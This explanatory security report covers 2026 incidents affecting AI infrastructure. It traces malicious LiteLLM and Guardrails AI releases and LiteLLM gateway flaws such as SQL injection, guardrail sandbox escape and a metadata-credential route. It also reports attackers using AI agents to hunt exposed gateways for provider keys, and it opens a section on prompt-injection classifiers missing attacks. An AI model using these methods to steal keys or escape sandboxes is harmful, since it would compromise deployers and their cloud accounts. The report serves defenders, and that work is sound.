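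PyPI helped the maintainers of LiteLLM and telnyx replace their tokens and persuaded both to adopt a safer way of publishing. It also had a faster procedure for quarantining a package without waiting for staff, once enough trusted researchers had examined and reported it. PyPI used this procedure for telnyx on 27 March, but the malicious releases still stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's.

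Aqua Security's first attempts to shut the attackers out by replacing credentials were incomplete. On 22 March, three days after the malicious Trivy release, TeamPCP still had enough access to rename 44 repositories in Aqua's internal GitHub organisation. Datadog also lists two later Trivy images, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, as compromised.

### Which safeguards would have broken the chain

Isolated builds would probably have been the most effective protection. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in a separate environment without publishing credentials, the malicious scanner could not have stolen a PyPI token from it. This protection doesn't require knowing which tool will be compromised. Dholakia and Jaff promised to split the pipeline into four separate environments, with security scans in one and publishing in another.

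Pinning Trivy to an earlier version would very likely have worked too. However, the attackers had moved the version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on, so projects that pinned the add-on by its label still received the malicious code. Pinning by checksum is reliable because a checksum is a number calculated from the file's exact contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. LiteLLM ran its builds on CircleCI, a different service, so it probably didn't receive the malware through the moved labels. Pinned versions also have to be updated eventually, and a project that updates while a malicious release is available can still install it.

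Short-lived publishing credentials would have stopped the attack at the next step. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, the registry recognises a project's pipeline and issues it a token that soon expires. The attackers uploaded the LiteLLM packages from outside the pipeline, perhaps days after they stole the token, and by then a short-lived token would have expired. Such a token would not have stopped an attacker who could act inside the pipeline while it was publishing.

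Deployers could have protected themselves without LiteLLM's help. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package an application uses. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. It also recommends waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. The malicious releases were available for about two and a half hours, so a one-day wait would have been enough.

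One objection to delays is that someone has to install a release before its problems show up. If everyone had waited three days, FutureSearch's computer would not have crashed on the first morning. Sonatype's experience partly answers this, because scanners can examine a release before anyone installs it. Delays also hold back urgent repairs, but Dependabot and Renovate, two common tools for updating dependencies, skip the delay for security fixes by default.

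### A second malicious release in October

LiteLLM's new defences faced a real attack seven months later, when its pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the release to a key for an internal tool, which an employee had accidentally put in a public repository in May. LiteLLM noticed quickly and removed the file, but never cancelled the key. In October an attacker used it to enter the tool and found a GitHub token with owner access to all of LiteLLM's repositories.

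Some controls worked at first. The attacker tried to redirect the release process through the normal approval route and failed, then used the owner's powers to switch the restriction off. Publishing had also normally required approval from a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to release fixes faster. Any two engineers could now approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

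The March repairs were designed to stop an attacker outside the release process, but the October attacker controlled it. LiteLLM had begun signing its Docker images after March so that users could verify where they came from, but in October its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. Customers who used the official Docker images had been the safest in March, but this time they were exposed because those images carried the malware. In November LiteLLM moved to a signing method that needs no stored key, so there is no longer a key to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still sign malware.

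The response was somewhat quicker. PyPI's copies were available for about 1 hour and 43 minutes, and the Docker images for about an hour longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. The security company Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. This is better evidence than anything from March that criminals want LiteLLM users' access to AI models. Nobody had identified the attacker by 26 October, and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

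Two of the four safeguards, isolated builds and short-lived credentials, would have done little against someone with an owner's control of the repositories. The other two, which deployers control, would also have worked in October. A company that waited a day before installing new versions, or stayed on a version it had already checked, would have avoided all three malicious releases.

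## Guardrails AI: a malicious release in May 2026

On 11 May 2026 an attacker uploaded a malicious version (0.10.1) of the Guardrails AI library to PyPI, where it stayed available for about two hours. The attacker was almost certainly TeamPCP, the group behind the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, and the library was a small target in a much larger campaign. Public databases took between five hours and 25 days to record the release, and some of their entries were wrong.

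### Two hours on PyPI

In their advisory, included in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), the maintainers put the upload at about 6 pm Pacific time. Outside researchers identified the malicious release within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. The security company SafeDep noted the quarantine at about 8:05 pm Pacific, according to its *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026).

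The advisory describes the affected users as those who installed 0.10.1 on 11 May. That date is correct in California, but 6 pm there was 1 am on 12 May in UTC, which many servers use for their logs. A company that searched such logs for installations of 0.10.1 on 11 May would have found none.

The attacker's only change was to add a few lines to the library. When an application on a Linux machine loaded the library, those lines downloaded a second program from the attacker's server and ran it. SafeDep found that they did nothing on Macs or Windows machines. This protected some laptops, but most servers run Linux. SafeDep also found that the lines did nothing if a developer installed the library without loading it, so an automated check that only installed the package would have detected no suspicious behaviour.

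SafeDep could not recover the second program. In OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), Google's open-source security team reported that the package stole credentials, tried to spread to other packages the victim could publish, and tried to stay on the machine. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* points out that the attacker could replace the second program at any time without publishing a new release, so two victims may not have run the same code.

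The attack probably had few victims. The package-tracking site DepScope counted about 54,000 downloads a week shortly before it. At that rate, the package would have had roughly 650 downloads in two hours across all versions, and only some of those would have been 0.10.1. LiteLLM's two malicious releases in March were downloaded more than 119,000 times.

PyPI's quarantine covered the whole project, so the clean versions became unavailable too. StableBuild, which keeps copies of old packages, lists version 0.8.2 as impossible to install from PyPI starting around 12 May. The maintainers advised users to go back to 0.10.0 and to install it from GitHub, because at first the usual installation command could not fetch it. In the meantime, any build that needed to download the library from PyPI would have failed.

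The next version, 0.10.2, was free of the malware. It came out on 4 June according to Snyk, 24 days after the malicious one.

### A stolen GitHub token

According to Gurucul's summary of the project's SECURITY_ADVISORY.md file, the attack began with an employee's stolen GitHub access token, a password that lets a program act on GitHub as that person. The attacker used the token to start automated jobs in several of the company's repositories. Those jobs exposed the company's publishing credentials, which the attacker used to upload version 0.10.1.

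This explanation fits the outside evidence. On 12 May SafeDep reported that the attacker had neither changed the project's public code nor run its normal release process, and that the source of the PyPI credentials was unknown. If the automated jobs leaked the credentials, the attacker could have uploaded the package from anywhere.

It is unclear how the attacker got the employee's token. Malicious npm packages published earlier that day collected GitHub tokens, so the employee may have installed one of them. But the campaign was already about two weeks old, so the theft could also have happened earlier in the campaign or before it began.

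Attackers had used this method before. GitHub describes it as common for attackers to steal access tokens and then add malicious jobs to the victim's repositories. In September 2025, PyPI (2025) reported that attackers had altered build jobs in many projects to steal PyPI tokens. PyPI cancelled the affected tokens, and the attackers do not appear to have used any of them on PyPI.

The project's PyPI page shows that Guardrails AI did not use Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system of short-lived credentials, for at least one earlier release, 0.9.1. The system might not have stopped this attack, because an attacker who can start jobs in a company's repositories may also be able to start the release job.

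### The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign

The attackers called their campaign "Mini Shai-Hulud", after the sandworms in *Dune*. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the campaign had been active since 29 April, according to the security company Socket. The malware was a worm that spread itself by stealing credentials from developers' machines and build servers, then using them to publish malicious versions of the packages those developers controlled.

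SafeDep counted 172 affected packages and 404 malicious versions in the wave of 11 May. The affected packages included some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath, and 42 from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious TanStack versions in six minutes.

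The affected packages had more than 518 million combined downloads, according to figures from the company OX Security cited by The Hacker News (2026). That total measures the packages' popularity, not how many people installed a malicious version. OX also found at least 400 GitHub repositories holding stolen credentials, which is much better evidence of harm.

Only two of the 172 packages, Guardrails AI and Mistral's Python library, were on PyPI. The npm malware looked for npm and GitHub credentials but not PyPI credentials, and the security company Wiz found that the PyPI malware worked quite differently. This suggests that a person used the stolen GitHub token to reach Guardrails AI, rather than the worm spreading there on its own. The link to the wider campaign is strong because both kinds of malware used the same attacker-controlled web address. That address also displayed a message signed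 "TeamPCP", which is weaker evidence because anyone could have signed it that way.

The attackers hit Guardrails AI in the same wave as website tools and office automation software, so they probably did not single it out for being a guardrail. SafeDep concluded that they wanted to reach as many kinds of developer as possible.

The campaign continued for months after the attack on Guardrails AI. On 4 August the same malware appeared in keyv, a popular JavaScript storage package, and eight related packages after an attacker took over the maintainer's GitHub account, according to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack*. On 28 August, two days after Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, Socket reported ten malicious versions of another package. All ten had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built, according to Socket's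 *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). It is unclear whether the same people carried out the May and August attacks.

### What the company's telemetry could show

In the advisory, the maintainers report that their telemetry, data on how people use the library, showed no requests from version 0.10.1 to the company's servers. They also reviewed their system and access logs and found "no evidence of user data exfiltration through our systems". Neither finding rules out that the malware stole passwords from the machines it reached.

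The malware ran on users' machines and contacted the attacker's server directly. That traffic would not have passed through Guardrails AI's systems, so the company's logs could not have recorded it.

The lack of requests is still weak evidence that few people used the release. The attacker had left the rest of the library intact, so a developer using 0.10.1 as usual might have contacted the company's servers, for example to install a validator. But an application could load the library without contacting the company, and loading it was enough to run the malware.

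The maintainers reviewed the logs to check whether an attacker with an employee's token and the company's deployment credentials had also broken into its online services, which include the Hub and Snowglobe, a product for testing chatbots. They found no sign of this but still announced that they would cancel every API key for both services at 2 pm Pacific on 13 May. That was sensible, because intruders don't always leave traces in logs.

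Despite their findings, the maintainers told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised, replace every credential on it, and check their GitHub account for changes they hadn't made. A hurried reader could see "no evidence" in the findings and skip these steps.

To learn what the malware took, a victim needs records from its own machines, network and cloud accounts. OpenAI, which was hit in the same campaign, investigated its systems. According to The Hacker News, it found that two employees were affected and that the attackers had taken a limited amount of credential material from code repositories those employees could open. A small company may not keep such records. If its build server erases itself after every job, the company may never find out what the malware did there, and replacing all the credentials is the only safe response.

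### When each feed carried the warning

Many companies learn about bad packages from automated feeds, which their security tools compare with the software they have installed. How soon a company learned about 0.10.1 depended heavily on which feed it used.

| Time after upload | Source | What a user could learn |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 hours | SafeDep's public analysis | Version 0.10.1 is malicious, and PyPI has quarantined the project |
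| About 5 hours | Malicious-package entry in OSV | Version 0.10.1 steals credentials and tries to spread |
| About 7½ days | GitHub advisory in OSV | Go back to 0.10.0 and replace all credentials |
| Almost 25 days | CVE-2026-45758 | Use 0.10.2 or 0.10.0, and replace all credentials |

The malicious-package entry appeared at 05:49 UTC (07:49 in Berlin) on 12 May. It was short and contained no cleanup advice, but a tool that used this feed could have flagged 0.10.1 by the start of the European working day.

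The GitHub advisory reached public databases on 19 May, the day GitHub finished reviewing it. Its text, written earlier, told users to replace their Hub and Snowglobe keys before 13 May, a deadline that had already passed. Gurucul dates the official advisory to 12 May, so people who followed the project directly probably had the maintainers' instructions a week before those who relied on the databases.

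The CVE record took even longer to appear. According to MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), GitHub reserved the number on 13 May but did not publish the record until 5 June. The GitHub advisory already listed the number on 19 May, so for 17 days users had a CVE number but no published record. The record appeared the day after 0.10.2 came out and recommends that version, so the maintainers may have been waiting for a clean release to offer.

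Several other feeds depended on the CVE record. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added it on 5 June, as did Spain's cybersecurity institute (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-45758*, 2026) and the Python community's advisory database (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-206*, 2026). A company that relied only on these databases would not have learned of the malicious release for more than three weeks.

The CVE record for the flaw in Guardrails AI's Hub installer became public on 12 May and listed only versions up to 0.6.7 as affected. Someone running 0.10.1 who searched for Guardrails AI's CVEs that day might have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

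The late CVE probably led to few extra installations, because PyPI had already blocked installation of the release. The delay mattered most to people who had installed 0.10.1 and did not know that they needed to replace their credentials. After LiteLLM's later malicious release, on 21 October 2026, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within four and a half hours. At that speed, the first misuse would have come before even the five-hour warning, and a user who waited for the CVE would have left the stolen credentials working for more than three weeks.

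Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* made a similar criticism early in the campaign, noting that tools based on CVEs had "no visibility" into it. Phoenix sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in making this criticism, but the dates support it.

The CVE system is also awkward for describing malicious releases. Version 0.10.1 is rated 9.6 out of 10 in its CVE record. In a note added on 8 June, CISA assessed its technical impact as "total" but its exploitation as "none". The second label suits an ordinary flaw with no known attacks, but this release was itself the attack. A deployer who ranked repairs mainly by known exploitation could have put it near the bottom.

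### Conflicting records

Some sites carried outdated advice on which version to install. The original advisory listed no fixed version above 0.10.1. Copies at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41973 · Pypi · Guardrails Ai* repeated this, while the CVE record recommended 0.10.2. Version 0.10.0 was also clean, but the outdated advice could have kept users on an old version unnecessarily.

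A more confusing error appears in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package*, which has two entries about malware in the library. One matches the maintainers' account. The other describes a 19 May attack on charting packages through a stolen npm account, and includes instructions to clear the npm cache. Guardrails AI is a Python library and was attacked on 11 May, so someone probably copied the text from another incident in the same campaign. A reader could reasonably conclude, however, that Guardrails AI had a second malicious release that month.

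The records also differ on when the malware ran. Safety's *PyPI* entry lists "install or import time", but SafeDep and Gurucul each compared the malicious version with the clean one and found that the malware ran only when an application loaded the library. Their account is more reliable. Safety's broader wording is still the better guide for a company that doesn't know whether anyone loaded the library after installing it, because replacing credentials unnecessarily does much less harm than leaving stolen ones in use.

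## LiteLLM: gateway flaws exploited in 2026

Attackers tried to exploit at least three flaws in the LiteLLM gateway in 2026, and probably used two other flaws to break into one gateway. These flaws were mistakes in the genuine software and its default settings, unlike the malicious releases of March and October.

### What the gateway holds and controls

LiteLLM supports more than 100 model providers and holds the keys for them. It can also link models to outside tools, such as databases and code repositories, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a study for the security company Wiz, reports that about a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM. That figure comes from Wiz's own data and may not hold for companies in general.

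The simplest way to profit from a break-in is LLMjacking, security researchers' term for stealing the provider keys and running models at the owner's expense. An attacker who controls the gateway could also read private prompts or change a model's reply on its way back. A changed reply is especially dangerous if it goes to a coding agent, which may carry out the instructions in it.

The gateway gives its users "virtual keys", so they never see the provider keys. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that ordinary users can call models and manage their own virtual keys, while a proxy administrator controls the whole gateway. The master key is the administrator's credential.

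The table lists the main flaws in the order they were fixed. Anyone who upgraded only far enough to fix an early flaw was still exposed to the later ones.

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What it allowed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrator rights, or a gateway with no master key | Running code as root | 1.82.0 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account | Changing administrators' settings | 1.83.0 |
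| CVE-2026-42208 | Network access | Reading the database | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | A valid key | Running commands | Probably 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Stealing provider keys | 1.83.9 at the latest |
| CVE-2026-40217 | Administrator rights, by default | Running code as root | 1.83.10 or 1.83.11 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Network access | Using connected tools | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-48710 | Network access to certain setups | Skipping the login check | 1.84.0 |
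| CVE-2026-145672 | Network access | Reading files | 1.103.10 and three parallel releases |

### A database flaw in key checking

When an application sends a request, the gateway looks up the application's key in a database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 pasted that key into the text of the database query, so a caller could write part of the query. This flaw is called SQL injection. The lookup happened before the gateway authenticated the caller, so an attacker needed no account. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an attacker could read the database and might be able to change it. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

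The company learned of the problem through LiteLLM's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws. It released the fix in version 1.83.7 on 19 April, according to Paganini (2026), *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*.

The first known attack came on 26 April. In *CVE-2026-42208*, written for the security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) puts it about 36 hours after disclosure, counting from 24 April, when the advisory entered GitHub's global database and automated tools could pick it up. LiteLLM had published the same advisory on its own project page on 20 April, so anyone who watched that page had more than five days to update before the attack.

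NVD published the CVE record on 8 May, 12 days after the first attack, so companies that waited for it had no warning before attacks began. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue the same day and gave US federal agencies until 11 May to deal with it.

The attacker directly targeted the three tables that hold users' keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's public database design or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards, so this is evidence of a well-prepared attempt but not of a theft. The KEV listing doesn't establish a theft either, because CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation. Clark still advised owners of internet-facing gateways that had run an affected version to assume a break-in and replace every key. This seems right, because a successful query would have left few signs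 for them to notice.

### A break-in that ended in cryptocurrency mining

In August Microsoft (2026) described a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that probably involved flaws in two different products.

CVE-2026-42271 is a flaw in LiteLLM's functions for testing a connection to an MCP tool. Anyone with a valid key could use these functions to run commands on the server. CVE-2026-48710 is a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM's server uses. A request with a false host name could make the login check apply to one function while the server ran another. By combining the two flaws, an attacker could run commands without a key.

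LiteLLM published its own advisory on the Starlette problem, fixed its own code in version 1.84.0, and added further hardening in later releases. According to the advisory text in OSV's *LiteLLM*, most deployments were not affected, because a firewall or a properly configured server in front of the gateway would reject the false host name. CVE-2026-42271 was probably fixed in version 1.83.7, when LiteLLM restricted its MCP test functions to administrators to address another flaw, CVE-2026-30623.

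Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers entered through the exposed gateway, but describes the evidence only as "consistent with" this pair of flaws. The attackers' next steps are better documented. They copied the gateway's settings, including provider keys, the master key and the database password. They installed mining software disguised as a normal system service and removed rival miners' scheduled jobs. Then they used the database password to copy model settings and virtual keys, and added their own login key so they could return.

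An owner who noticed only the mining might have deleted the miner and assumed the problem was fixed, even though the attackers would still have had the keys.

Updating LiteLLM doesn't prevent every such break-in. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a case from the security company Darktrace in which miners reached a LiteLLM server through an ordinary remote login left open to the internet. One expert said this pattern had been familiar since at least 2018, but was more serious here because of what the machine could access.

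### A read-only account with an administrator's powers

Check Point's October findings concern two flaws that an attacker could exploit with a non-administrator account. CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check on the function that changes the gateway's configuration. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* explains that even users with LiteLLM's read-only role could call this function. An attacker could then read files, steal credentials or, as Palmer reports, make the gateway load malicious Python code from cloud storage. CVE-2026-59823 let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and capture the provider keys.

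SEC Consult's *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* records that the consultancy wrote to BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, about the first of these flaws on 26 February. It got no reply until it asked again on 10 March, and a patch reached a test build on 1 April. *LiteLLMの脆弱性* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security news report, says that by early September Zenity had seen real attempts to exploit the flaw. Deployers who first heard of it from the October coverage learned of it about six months after the fix.

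In its April security update, LiteLLM rated the flaw high, not critical, and stressed that an attacker needed a valid key. That requirement offers less protection the more keys a company has issued. If every employee and application has one, a single stolen laptop may give an attacker the key they need. Check Point advised deployers to test whether the restrictions on their limited accounts work.

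After the March attack, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started a bug bounty. The company says the bounty pays for supply-chain problems and for access without a login. By that description, someone who found another way to turn an ordinary account into an administrator account would earn nothing, which looks like a gap in the incentives.

### Guardrails that administrators write as code

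The most serious flaw Wiz found was in a guardrail feature. LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails in Python, so a company can add checks that no ready-made product offers, such as a rule about its own account numbers. But the gateway then has to run whatever code they write, in the same environment as the provider keys.

When an administrator tested a guardrail, LiteLLM tried to contain its code by searching it for dangerous patterns and running it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. The flaw, CVE-2026-59821, was that the gateway did neither when an administrator registered a guardrail for actual use. It also ran the code at once, without waiting for a request to a model, as Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports.

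In Wiz's test, the code ran as root, the account with full control, inside the gateway's container. This access was enough to reach the secrets available to the gateway. It did not automatically give control of the host machine, because a container is partly isolated from its host.

LiteLLM scored the flaw 2.1 out of 10, or low, because an attacker needed a privileged account. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives it 7.2. The two scores use different versions of CVSS, which may explain some of the gap. Red Hat also assumed a highly privileged attacker, so the main disagreement is about the damage. Red Hat counted full control of the gateway process as a complete compromise, which is more convincing because the gateway holds so many keys.

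A low score also poorly reflects the risk to gateways that had no master key. GitLab notes that the software could treat anyone who called one as an administrator. Version 1.82.0 fixed both problems in February, though only the code execution flaw received a CVE.

In April, the German security company X41 D-Sec published *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM*, which describes a flaw in the sandbox itself, now CVE-2026-40217, and scores it at 8.7. That score assumes an attacker with an ordinary account, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) notes that default configurations require an administrator's credential. LiteLLM replaced its home-made sandbox with RestrictedPython, an existing tool for limiting Python code. The advisory text that DepScope reproduces recommends version 1.83.11, but its summary line gives 1.83.10, so 1.83.11 is the safer choice. Upgrading to 1.82.0 to fix the registration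 flaw did not fix this one.

Obsidian then combined the sandbox escape with two more flaws, CVE-2026-47101 and CVE-2026-47102, to gain administrator access from an ordinary account and then run code. This weakens the argument that a flaw deserves a low severity rating if only administrators can reach it.

Custom guardrails could also leak credentials without an attacker. In March LiteLLM disclosed that if a guardrail returned the whole request as its result, the gateway could log the caller's API key in plain text. Administrators could see the key in spending logs, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could see it there. LiteLLM rated the incident high severity and did not know how long it had lasted.

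### Invalid credentials that opened tool sessions

The second Wiz flaw, CVE-2026-59822, affected the gateway's connections to MCP tools. For these connections, LiteLLM accepted either one of its own keys or a token for an outside service such as GitHub. If a credential was not a valid LiteLLM key, LiteLLM treated it as a possible outside token and opened a session anyway, so even a made-up credential worked. Wiz confirmed the problem on hundreds of internet-facing gateways.

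The damage depended on which tools the deployer had opened to all users. LiteLLM's documentation recommended that setting for internal knowledge bases, calendars and other low-risk tools. The flaw gave strangers access to these tools too, although a deployer would naturally take "all users" to mean everyone with an account. A company's internal knowledge base is not low-risk if strangers can search it. If the deployer had opened a database or code repository in the same way, an attacker could run queries or read the code.

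This flaw did not give attackers the administrator access they needed to exploit the guardrail flaw, so they could not combine the two. An unchanged default master key could give them that access.

LiteLLM fixed the session flaw in version 1.84.0 in April, but the CVE was not published until 8 July. For about ten weeks, the repaired code was public while companies that follow CVE feeds had no notice from them that they needed to update. Wiz saw an attack on its decoy servers on 7 July, the day before the CVE was published. It is unclear whether the attackers learned of the flaw from the repair. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 2 September.

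### The 9.6% figure

In February, Wiz used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways. It reported that 9.6% of them accepted the default master key or required none. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) gives the exact count as 294, of which 191 had no key set and 103 still used the example key from LiteLLM's setup guide.

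The two groups need different repairs. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key treated every caller as an administrator, which upgrading fixes. An owner who copied the example key has to change it, because it remains valid after an upgrade. In September the setup guide still used the example key, above a comment telling readers to replace it before any real use. If the guide generated a random key for each installation, readers wouldn't need to notice the comment.

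The 9.6% covers only LiteLLM installations that can be reached from the public internet, because Shodan cannot find the others. The share among all installations is probably lower, since careful companies keep their gateways on internal networks, and people who leave a gateway exposed are probably also more likely to keep the default key. Some of the 294 may have been trial systems with nothing worth stealing, or decoys set up by other researchers. The scan also misses internal gateways that still have the default key, which any employee or intruder on the network could use.

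The figure is also out of date. The scan was already seven months old when Expert Insights wrote in September that nearly one in ten public gateways "still accepts" the default key. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 apparent gateways. Most seemed to be decoys or test systems, so nobody can work out a current rate from them.

### A route to cloud credentials that LiteLLM left open

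Wiz also described a way to get from the gateway into the cloud account it runs in, which LiteLLM did not change. Administrators can create pass-through routes, which forward requests to any address they choose, and the gateway doesn't check whether that address is internal. Cloud servers can usually get temporary credentials from an internal address called the metadata service, so an administrator could use a pass-through route to obtain them. Amazon's newer version of the service requires extra information in each request, but Wiz found that LiteLLM's option to forward this information bypasses the protection.

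LiteLLM treats administrators as trusted. An administrator can already manage the provider connections and write code that the gateway runs, so a fixed ban on internal addresses would do little to limit them. It would also break legitimate routes for companies that run their own models at internal addresses. The project's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as failing to set a master key. Shriki concedes much of this and doesn't count the route as a vulnerability.

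Wiz is concerned that someone with administrator access to the gateway may not be someone the company trusts with its cloud account. If the gateway has a default key or no key, anyone on the internet could use the route. Even the person who runs the gateway may have no authority over the cloud account.

Wiz has the better argument on the default setting. An attacker can also hold the administrator role, and in 2026 researchers published several ways to get it or its powers. LiteLLM could block the metadata address by default and let administrators who need access lift the block in the server's own configuration, which someone with only a stolen key could not change. Internal models would keep working. LiteLLM has already made a similar change by no longer treating every caller as an administrator when no master key is set, even though under its policy a missing key is the deployer's mistake.

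Even if LiteLLM doesn't change its position, deployers can block the gateway from reaching the metadata service, or give the gateway's server so few cloud permissions that stolen credentials would be of little use. As of September, The Hacker News had found no reports of anyone using this route against a real deployment.

### Automated searches and a new flaw in December

Amazon reported on 13 November that attackers were using AI agents to find exposed instances of LiteLLM and similar tools, extract the provider keys, test them and pool the ones that worked. The attackers also used the stolen keys to run the models that carried out further searches, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026).

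Amazon learned this because some of its decoy servers posed as language model services between 3 October and 5 November. The attackers' agents used these servers as their model provider, and so sent Amazon their instructions, records of tools used and notes on findings.

The agents mostly relied on ordinary weaknesses, such as unfinished installations, management pages with no login, and LiteLLM's default master key. They also sent requests to cloud metadata services, although Digital Matters doesn't connect that method to LiteLLM.

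The hundreds of targets mentioned in the notes were not necessarily all victims. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that the evidence comes from decoys, not investigations at affected companies. An agent may also record an attack as successful when it failed. Still, the attackers' interest in keys is well supported. Wiz ran decoys for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Jensen and Wang found that the attacker behind October's malicious release searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to AI models.

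Obscurity protects a small company less than it used to, because a routine automated search can now find a gateway that no human attacker would have bothered to look for.

The newest flaw, CVE-2026-145672, became public on 6 December 2026 and lets someone without an account read files from the gateway's server. OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10* (2026) lists fixes in versions 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5, and reports no known attacks or public attack code on the day of publication. The only score, from VulnCheck, is 10.0, the maximum. It assumes an attacker gains full control over the server as well as access to its files. That seems high for a flaw that only reads files, but it would make sense if they included the master key. Automated searches are under way, so deployers should update immediately whatever the right score is.

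LiteLLM has announced that it plans to start releasing its most urgent fixes through a private registry and publishing the code and advisory later, so that customers can update before attackers study the fix. This would have let some companies patch CVE-2026-42208 before it was disclosed. Users without access to the registry, however, would unknowingly keep running vulnerable software until the advisory came out, and if the private fix leaked, attackers could use it against them before they could update.

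### Whether to keep the keys in one place

A gateway lets a company cancel a provider key in one place, cap each team's spending and record who used which model. Applications hold only virtual keys, so a key leaked from one application does limited harm.

Centralising keys in a gateway means that one break-in can expose them all. Suppose a company runs ten applications, each with a different provider key and an independent 2% chance of a break-in during a year. The company has about an 18% chance of losing at least one key, but almost no chance of losing all ten. If it moves the keys to a gateway that also has a 2% chance of a break-in, the expected number of stolen keys stays at 0.2 a year, but the company now has a 2% chance of losing all ten at once. On these numbers, centralising helps only if the gateway is harder to break into than a typical application, or if the company can respond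 faster to a break-in.

An internet-facing LiteLLM server in 2026 probably failed the first condition, because it was a known target and attackers could exploit several of its flaws without an account. A gateway on an internal network, with a strong master key and prompt updates, could well have met the condition. CVE-2026-35029 would still have been dangerous there, because an attacker needed only an ordinary account to exploit it.

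The calculation leaves out the access a gateway can provide beyond the provider keys. An attacker with a stolen provider key can run up a bill, but one who takes over the gateway may also reach internal tools and the surrounding cloud account. Companies can avoid much of this extra risk, for example by using LiteLLM to manage keys and budgets without connecting it to a production database.

Microsoft recommends treating gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", which means protecting them like a company's most sensitive systems. It also advises keeping provider keys in a dedicated secrets manager instead of the gateway's settings. This would have hindered the attackers in the case it described, who began by reading those settings, but an intruder who controls the gateway can still request any key that the gateway is allowed to use. Large organisations could limit the damage further by running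 separate gateways for separate departments, each with its own provider keys, but they would lose some of the convenience of central control and have several servers to update each time LiteLLM fixed a flaw.

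## Prompt-injection classifiers: missed attacks and false alarms

A prompt-injection classifier can score an attack as harmless and let it reach the model, even if the company has installed every gateway update. How often this happens is hard to estimate. In published tests, one widely used open classifier caught between 0.5% and 99.9% of attacks, depending on the kind of text and how many false alarms the testers allowed.

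### From text to a score

Most prompt-injection classifiers are small language models that their developers trained on texts labelled "safe" or "injection". The classifier splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates one number for each label, here called s for "safe" and i for "injection". A standard formula turns the two numbers into a score between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718:

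score = e^i ÷ (e^s + e^i)

A classifier score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten texts with that score are attacks, even though it looks like a probability. Open training datasets usually contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts (Gakh and Bahsi, *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, 2025), whereas attacks are rare in real traffic.

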